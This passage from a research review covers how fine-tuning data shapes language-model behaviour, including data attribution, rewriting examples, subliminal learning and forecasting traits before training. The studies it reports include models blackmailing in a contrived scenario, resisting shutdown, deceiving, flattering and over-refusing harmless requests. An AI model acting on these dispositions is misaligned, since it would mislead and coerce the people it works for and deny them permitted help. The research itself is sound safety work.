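Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the other behaviors. The model may learn them a little from every SFT document, including documents on unrelated topics. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already contain one or more assistant personas with these habits, and almost any SFT data elicits them by making the model act like an assistant.

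The coding-only result fits both explanations. A language model wrote the coding answers, which may carry traces of its general style or may merely signal that an assistant is speaking.

Other tests support the elicitation explanation. The mid-trained model often strayed from the question, and only 14.5% of its responses were usable assistant answers, compared with 49% for the fine-tuned model and 98% for the published OLMo 3. Rosser and Lee found that, for some behaviors, starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," or counting only its usable answers closed the whole gap with the fine-tuned model. Gaps remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal.

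They also cut off the published model's responses just before a behavior appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model mostly showed the same behaviors, except for validating feelings and refusing requests. The test is somewhat biased toward elicitation, because the published model's opening sentences may already lead up to the behavior.

The mid-trained model could have already learned an assistant's habits, because its mid-training data included Tülu 3, an instruction dataset from which OLMo's developers adapted their SFT data. To reduce this overlap, Rosser and Lee repeated some of the experiments on the model from before mid-training. Only 0.6% of its answers were usable, and starting them with "Okay," didn't help. After four times as much fine-tuning, the model became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviors.

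Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially when they removed 10% of the data to make the model validate feelings less. Training only on narrow data also reproduced the behaviors less fully than it had after mid-training. Both results suggest that mid-training made the behaviors easier to elicit. However, the models that showed less of a behavior often behaved less like assistants, so part of the apparent success may again be due to poor fine-tuning.

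The elicitation explanation fits validating feelings least well. Tests on the mid-trained model suggest that SFT taught this behavior, yet filtering the data failed to remove it. The influence may have been spread across many documents, or the methods may have selected the wrong ones.

The small scale of the fine-tuning also makes it more likely that it drew out behavior the model already had. A LoRA run on 1% of the data is less able to teach new behavior than the full SFT run, where particular groups of documents might matter more.

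### Swapping responses instead of deleting prompts

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) gives evidence that the responses in SFT data can matter a lot even when filtering fails. It studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told it is wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario. OLMo 3 had none of these traits after SFT, although it may not be capable enough to attempt the blackmail.

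The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of OLMo's SFT prompts, changing only which model wrote the responses. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with OLMo's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Negative emotion depended little on which model wrote the responses, and was lower with OLMo's prompts than with Gemini's own.

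The researchers then looked for the prompts behind each trait. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and OLMo's for the rest produced date confusion, and doing the reverse removed it. Swapping responses in the same way for the 540 prompts that led to roleplay had the same effect on blackmail. But deleting either set of prompts while keeping Gemini's responses to the others barely changed the trait.

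Swapping responses gives the model examples of what to do instead, while deleting them leaves it to generalize from Gemini's remaining responses. Google DeepMind's researchers couldn't tell whether those contain milder versions of the trait or indicate what kind of assistant would have written them. Gemini's responses to 89 safety prompts, under 1% of the data, were enough to increase blackmail, which suggests that many different subsets could have this effect.

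These results count against the simplest version of elicitation, in which any assistant data would bring out one fixed persona. They are compatible with a version in which the pretrained model contains many personas and the training responses affect which one it adopts. The newly trained models also didn't simply copy the traits of the models that wrote those responses, since they doubted the date less and blackmailed more than those models did.

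### Why accurate scores wouldn't solve the problem

If either explanation is right, example-level attribution could fail to find anything worth deleting even if every score were correct.

Take elicitation first. Suppose any SFT document helps to bring out a persona, and the strength of a behavior after training on n documents is

B(n) = 1 − exp(−n/500)

With 25,000 documents, B is practically 1. It stays there when 2,500 are removed, and removing 22,500 lowers it only to 0.993. Every document has the same leave-one-out effect, which is close to zero, so even an accurate influence function would not help a developer rank the documents. This is the two-copy problem described earlier, but with 25,000 documents that need not resemble one another.

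A similar problem arises when many documents each teach a little of the behavior, even if their effects add up perfectly. If all 25,000 documents contribute equally, removing any 10% weakens the behavior by 10%, so a perfect ranking is no better than a random one. If the contributions instead follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is half its mean, removing the true top 10% would weaken the behavior by about 19%, compared with about 10% for random removal. Most of the behavior would still remain, and a test with 100 questions might not detect the difference.

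Filtering should work better when the remaining data can't supply what was removed. For example, coding problems can't teach a model much virology, though they can apparently teach it to sound like an assistant. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of pretraining data. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, the filtered models scored noticeably lower on a test of hazardous biology knowledge.

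### Rewriting influential examples

A developer can also keep an influential prompt and change its response. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with deleting examples and with doubling their weight. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from Tülu 3. They measured the average log-probability of short abstaining answers to 300 such questions. They used EK-FAC to score every training example, then selected the 1,600 with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, each 2.5% of the data. For every intervention, they retrained from the same starting model with the same data order.

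If the scores were right, doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples or deleting the lowest-scoring ones would make the model abstain more, and doing the reverse would make it abstain less. But the effects were weak, changed over the course of training and sometimes went the wrong way. Using other weights, or between 1.25% and 5% of the data, didn't produce a consistent pattern.

Rewriting worked much better. The models abstained more after Luo and colleagues replaced the responses with abstentions, and less after they replaced them with statements of compliance. Both effects were generally larger than those of rewriting random examples, and they grew with the number of examples rewritten. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained with 1,600 responses rewritten as abstentions.

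| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The models also abstained more often when they shouldn't have. Replacing the lowest-scoring examples with abstentions lowered the share of OLMo 2 7B's abstentions that were justified from 77% to 68%, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 73%. But the gains were largest for the two kinds of question used to compute the scores, so the models hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. For questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting influential examples didn't consistently beat rewriting random ones.

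The replacement responses were stock sentences, which limits what the experiment shows about practical repairs. Many different prompts received one of 80 general abstentions or one of 20 statements that don't answer the prompt, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." A developer would normally want a correct, specific answer, which might affect the model less.

### Influence as a way of locating examples

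The influence formula suggests why rewriting can have a larger effect than reweighting. Deleting one of N examples, z, should change the measurement by about −I(z)/N. Replacing z with a rewritten version z′ also adds the influence of z′, so the predicted change is [I(z′) − I(z)]/N.

Suppose an ordinary answer has an influence of −0.2 on abstention, and an abstaining answer to the same prompt would have an influence of +3. Deleting the example should raise measured abstention by 0.2/N, while replacing the ordinary answer with the abstaining one should raise it by 3.2/N, 16 times as much. Reweighting the example can only strengthen or weaken the original answer's effect, which may be very small.

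However, Luo and colleagues selected examples by I(z), which describes only the original response, and it isn't obvious why this should identify prompts where a new response would have a large effect. One plausible reason is that a weight matrix's gradient combines the layer's input activations with the gradients at its outputs. Rewriting the response keeps the activations on the prompt but changes many of the output gradients. If a prompt activates the model in much the same way as unanswerable questions do, training on it could increase or decrease abstention, depending on the response.

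Several of Luo and colleagues' findings fit this. In the model's activations, examples at both ends of the ranking resembled unanswerable questions more than ordinary examples did. On OLMo 2 1B, selecting examples by the absolute size of their influence worked about as well as using the signed score. When the researchers replaced the responses with abstaining ones and recomputed the scores on the same trained model, the scores rose, and those of the originally lowest-scoring examples changed from negative to positive. The formula thus correctly predicted the direction of the rewriting's effect, but Luo and colleagues didn't compare the effect's predicted and actual sizes.

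On OLMo 2 1B, influence functions also found better examples to rewrite than the alternatives, which included TRAK, gradient similarity and a probe for unanswerable questions. The probe worked about as well as influence functions when the new responses discouraged abstention, but much less well when they encouraged it, probably because many of the examples it selected already contained abstentions. Rankings from OLMo 2 1B were also useful for the other three models, so a developer may be able to find suitable prompts with a small model.

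This is good evidence that influence scores can locate examples worth changing, but it doesn't show that they predict the effect of reweighting, which is what the formula estimates. The failed reweighting tests are only moderate evidence that the scores are inaccurate, because the tests could also fail if the scores were accurate but the effects were too small to detect. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the predicted effect sizes with the variation between seeds.

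Using influence functions to edit training data doesn't always work on language models. Infusion, a 2026 method, uses them to make small changes to training examples, but Luo and colleagues report that it reliably changed behavior only in image models.

### Refusal

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with safety refusals on OLMo 2 7B. They measured results early in fine-tuning, while the model's safety was still improving. The first five score columns in the table are for tests with harmful or jailbreak prompts, where higher is safer, and the average is their unweighted mean. XSTest checks whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests, and a higher score is again better.

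| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak | Do-Anything-Now | TrustLLM | WildGuard | HarmBench | Average | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.2 | 69.3 | 76.3 | 93.7 | 84.1 | 80.5 | 51.6 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Highest-scoring | 88.0 | 75.0 | 80.3 | 95.2 | 85.9 | 84.9 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Lowest-scoring | 83.1 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.8 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 79.5 | 67.3 | 75.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 50.4 |
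| Rewritten to comply | Highest-scoring | 33.4 | 56.7 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten to comply | Lowest-scoring | 47.1 | 54.7 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.4 | 54.9 | 42.0 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 34.6 | 52.0 | 57.3 | 67.7 | 63.1 | 54.9 | 44.4 |
| Weight doubled | Highest-scoring | 77.9 | 66.0 | 75.3 | 92.4 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 53.6 |
| Weight doubled | Lowest-scoring | 78.4 | 65.7 | 76.3 | 93.5 | 86.3 | 80.0 | 54.4 |
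| Weight doubled | Random | 79.3 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 79.9 | 52.4 |
| Deleted | Highest-scoring | 78.4 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 94.7 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 47.2 |
| Deleted | Lowest-scoring | 78.4 | 67.7 | 77.3 | 93.2 | 82.5 | 79.8 | 51.6 |
| Deleted | Random | 76.3 | 64.3 | 72.8 | 92.1 | 80.6 | 77.2 | 60.0 |

Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals raised the average safety score by 4.4 points, but it halved the XSTest score. Luo and colleagues interpret the drop as over-refusal and conclude that the method needs refinement before developers use it for safety. But over-refusal can't fully explain the lower XSTest scores, because they also fell when the rewritten responses complied.

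Influence was less clearly useful for finding examples here than for abstention. Rewriting random examples to comply lowered the average safety score by about 26 points, the same amount as rewriting those with the lowest influence scores. Only rewriting those with the highest influence scores had a larger effect.

Doubling or deleting examples changed the averages by at most about 3 points. Doubling the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the average, and deleting them lowered it less than deleting random examples did. These differences may be noise, but they don't support the predictions.

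Deletion did reduce refusal in OLMo 3, possibly because more of the data was removed. Rosser and Lee removed 10% or 25%, while Luo and colleagues removed 2.5% from a dataset that already contained carefully chosen safety examples. If a tenth of Luo and colleagues' 64,000 examples taught refusal, deleting 1,600 of those would leave three quarters of them in place. The coding-only model did not refuse, which shows that refusal in OLMo 3 depended on a limited part of the data, and Rosser and Lee may have removed most of that part.

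The selection method may matter as well. The two methods that worked best on OLMo 3 both started from a description of refusal. The probe was trained to separate responses that fit the description from those that didn't, and the judge rated how far each document might encourage the behavior, even indirectly. EK-FAC instead looked for examples that made 300 particular refusals more likely, and examples can do this through wording or style without encouraging refusal in general. The two experiments also used different models, tests and amounts of training, so comparing them can't isolate any one cause.

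Removing a small amount of data can be enough when the examples push strongly in one direction, as the mislabeled pairs in OLMo 2's preference data did. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* found that removing such pairs didn't worsen over-refusal on XSTest, whereas adding stock refusals, as Luo and colleagues did, made over-refusal worse. Deletion may therefore work better for removing a mistaken lesson about refusal than for removing one of many consistent lessons.

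## Forecasting a disposition before training

Most of the experiments so far started from a behavior that a trained model had already shown. A developer who wants to prevent a disposition has to judge the data before training on it. The gradients or activations then have to come from the starting model, and they describe the data's effect only while the model being trained stays close to that starting point.

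### One gradient step

For a single step of plain gradient descent, the forecast uses the same approximation as LESS. A measurement f changes by about

Δf ≈ −η ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ ∇L(θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the starting parameters, η for the step size and L for the loss on the new data. Both gradients change as the parameters move, and the formula ignores this.

A forecast based on the first gradient can miss a change that appears later in training, as a model with two parameters shows. Let the loss be ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − θ₁)², let the measurement be f = θ₂, and start with both parameters at 0. The first gradient is −1 for θ₁ and 0 for θ₂, so the one-step forecast is that f won't change. But as θ₁ rises, the second term of the loss pulls θ₂ up too, and training ends with both at 1. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes fine-tuning that damages a model's safety in this way. The first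 gradient barely overlaps with the directions that safety depends on, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path toward them.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared a one-step forecast with real training on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf measured the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, on 75 groups of prompts unrelated to the training data. The forecast used the first step the Adam optimizer would take on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure version raised the measurement more in 69% of the groups, but the gap between the two versions was only about 7% of the effect they shared.

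He then fine-tuned the model and measured again at six checkpoints. Across prompt groups, the forecasts correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80, up to step 375. These correlations are weaker evidence of long-range forecasting than they appear, because the ratio of actual to forecast change was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375. Most of the movement that the forecast captured had therefore already happened by step 20.

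The correlation also mostly reflects which prompts have answers that shift easily, whatever the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* similarly found that the starting model's activations on the evaluation prompts could predict detailed alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning. A developer choosing between datasets needs to know which data are worse, and Nadaf's forecast did badly at this. A first training step on ordinary chat pointed toward misaligned answers more than a first step on insecure code did. When a language model judged free-form answers after training, the models trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%. This is the opposite of the usual result, but the rates are low enough that the reversal may not be real, and the work was done by one researcher on one model.

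*Follow the Gradient* gives more encouraging evidence for gradient similarity. The researchers scored all 939,343 examples in the instruction dataset Tülu 3 by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses, and removed the top 20%. Training models from three families on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%. Filtering with an LLM judge reduced it less. The removed data included failed tool calls and arithmetic problems told as stories, which a person screening for safety would probably have kept.

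The same researchers tested whether gradients connect insecure code to harmful answers on other subjects. The gradients of insecure code matched those of the harmful answers more closely than the gradients of secure code did, with an AUC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. However, these gradients came from models already fine-tuned on the insecure code, so the result is stronger evidence that gradients can explain misalignment than that they can forecast it.

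### Forecasting from activations

The projection difference, used earlier to rank examples, can also forecast a trait. It builds on the trait directions of *Persona Vectors* (2025). Researchers usually find such a direction by subtracting the model's average activations on answers without the trait from those on answers with it. Nadaf's version keeps the text of the answers identical and varies only the system prompt, which describes the speaker as reckless or cautious. The forecast for a dataset is the average projection difference of its examples, using only the starting model's activations. A large positive value means the data show more of the trait than the model already does.

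Like other probes, this forecast relies on the assumption that the trait will carry over from the training data to other subjects, whereas an influence function is meant to calculate whether it will. The assumption is sometimes reasonable. Nadaf found a set of persona directions before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions changed nothing. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked more than the persona. Persona directions also seem durable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from very early checkpoints of Apertus-8B could still steer the finished assistant.

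Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a different way of using activations to forecast the effects of training. They average the starting model's activations on the last token of each training example, multiply the average by a constant α, and add it to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If the answers change, they forecast that training would change them too. They tested this on datasets from which people and language models had removed any visible reference to the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favorite.

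| Target | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

A keyword search and GPT-4o detected none of these preferences in the data, so the forecasts did better than reading the text by getting the direction right in three of four cases. But the forecast for Reagan missed most of the change, and the one for New York had the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also reported the best result over values of α from 0 to 8, whereas a developer would have to choose α before knowing the outcome. With 256 Reagan examples, raising α from 2 to 3 lowered the forecast from 17.6% to 10.0%.

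### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, is especially hard to detect by reading the training data. A researcher gives a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and asks it to continue lists of numbers. The researcher discards any output that isn't a plain list of numbers and trains a "student" model on the rest. If both started as the same model, the student often acquires the trait too.

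A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters are θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change, and the student starts at θ₀ and trains to match the teacher's outputs under a squared-error loss. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, so the student's first step is

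step = η JᵀJΔ

Now suppose the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step on a loss T, so that Δ = −α∇T(θ₀), with α now standing for the size of that step. The student's step then changes T by about

∇T(θ₀)ᵀ(η JᵀJΔ) = −(η/α)‖JΔ‖²

This can't be positive, so matching the teacher on any prompts either moves the student toward the trait or leaves it where it was. With a different starting model, the student would have its own J and ∇T, and the change could have either sign. The argument covers only small changes to a teacher's parameters, but many experiments give the teacher its trait through a system prompt, which changes no parameters, and the trait still passes to the student.

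In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) give evidence that the numbers have no meaningful connection to the animal. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the link were an association learned from text, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the student's preference shifted 1.9 times as much with the noise as without it in Gemma 2B, and 1.3 times as much in Llama 3.1 8B. If the link is an accident of one model's weights, reading the numbers won't reveal it. A gradient computed on that model still might, since the change in T above is a product of two gradients at θ₀.

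Hadley and Gultepe tested this on the starting model, before fine-tuning. For teachers biased by adding an animal's direction to their activations, the average gradient of the number data with respect to the activations pointed partly along that direction, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. For teachers biased by a system prompt, neither model showed a signal. They also subtracted the average activations on unbiased number lists from those on the biased lists, which is close to a projection difference, and found no trace of the animal. Gradients therefore have a limited advantage over activations. The researchers also already had the directions to compare against, and they say they probably would not have identified the animals without them.

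Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, scored examples and tokens and then retrained, using three models and three animals for each. For one Qwen model that had learned to prefer dogs, the 30% of samples that EK-FAC ranked highest were enough to produce the full effect. The ranking was less informative for elephants, and scores for whole samples were almost useless on OLMo 3 except for dogs. Scores for single tokens worked better. EK-FAC was the most consistent gradient method at the token level, while the cosine similarity of gradients had no significant effect in over a third of the settings. Curvature therefore seems to matter here, unlike in the bad-advice experiment on OLMo 3.

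Those scores used the final parameters of a model that already had the preference, so they weren't forecasts. Neither study ranked single examples on the starting model and then trained on the result. Such a ranking may be difficult because the calculation above assumes that the student sees the teacher's full output probabilities, but a number list contains only one sampled token at each position. The sampling noise in one list could easily hide a signal visible in the average of thousands.

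### Forecasts checked by training

In the largest test of forecasts so far, which didn't use gradients, Chen, Lee and colleagues (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehavior, including flattery and deception. Each forecast was about whether training would significantly increase how often a model chose the bad option in multiple-choice questions. Some datasets were harmless, and others contained one kind of bad behavior, alone or mixed into ordinary conversations.

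Chen and colleagues' forecaster uses a language model to rate how coherently the dataset encourages the behavior in question and how strongly it encourages misbehavior of any kind. A logistic regression combines these ratings with how often that behavior had emerged in other training runs and how often the target model already showed it. They tested the forecaster on the five most capable models, with datasets that had not been used to fit the regression, and it reached an AUC of 0.801. Frontier models asked for a direct forecast reached 0.48 to 0.65, and models predicting their own behavior did slightly worse than chance.

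The probabilities were moderately useful. Misbehavior increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.172, compared with 0.134 for the regression. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs, ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, but its error was 0.206, worse than always predicting 22%. The regression relied almost entirely on the general rating, which is the same for every behavior in a dataset. The regression therefore seems better at identifying harmful datasets than at predicting which trait a dataset will produce.

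Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to filter real conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered data added the least misbehavior in all four models tested, with one tie, but the comparison with deleting the same number of random examples was mixed. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit of filtering was too small to detect.

Reading the data should be a less reliable way to forecast a disposition when the data look ordinary. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for such cases automatically and found 6,575 small datasets that each induce at least one of eight behaviors. After training on one set of everyday questions and answers, for example, a model responded to criticism with repeated apologies. One of their search methods trains a language model to rewrite ordinary answers and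 rewards each rewrite according to its one-step influence, meaning how much one training step on it would favor replies that show the behavior. Actual fine-tuning confirmed the effect for many of the resulting datasets. This is good evidence that one-step influence can help create data with a chosen side effect. However, Ye and colleagues kept only the datasets that worked, so their results are weak evidence of how often such estimates are wrong.

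Twenty-one machine-learning researchers predicted the side effects of 64 of these datasets. In 63% of cases, they named a behavior that the dataset induced, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the model's lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced, so giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. But in 57% of cases, the model named the behavior that the dataset had been built to induce, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so it did learn something from the examples. The search had favored datasets whose effects language models failed to predict, which makes this a harder test than ordinary data would be.

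### Traits that nobody has named

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the trait first. Even the surprising datasets came from a search for eight listed behaviors. Ye and colleagues cite a case from practice in which business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 increased dishonesty, which was discovered after deployment. Someone could have computed that dataset's influence on honesty beforehand, but only if they had thought to check it, and nobody would have written a query for the goblin habit.

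The difficulty is with f, since the gradient on the training data doesn't depend on any trait. One possible remedy is to generate candidate traits from the data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, do this for preference data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They test which features differ between the preferred and rejected responses, then show the resulting concepts to a developer, who can decide which ones the model should learn. On Dolci, an open preference dataset, their method pointed to flattery and weaker safeguards, and a model was easier to jailbreak after training on Dolci. A developer could define a measurement for each concept and then compute influence on that measurement. But a trait has to show in the activations to be listed, and Hadley and Gultepe's number data would probably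 not have put the animals on the list.

Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misbehavior, without predicting which kind. Their general rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of behaviors that emerged after training. They haven't yet tested whether it would flag behaviors left out when fitting the forecaster, and it wouldn't cover a harmless oddity like the goblins.

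A developer could also train a small model on the data and compare its answers before and after, which doesn't require naming a trait in advance or approximating the effect of training. Ye and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to find datasets with side effects, and 72% of these datasets had the same side effect in all five other models they tried, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Among the datasets whose side effects no language model had predicted, 53% did. Because they selected the datasets for their effect on the small model, these figures don't show how often a small model would miss an effect that appears in a large one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among weaker models trained on the same data forecast misbehavior less accurately than the regression did.
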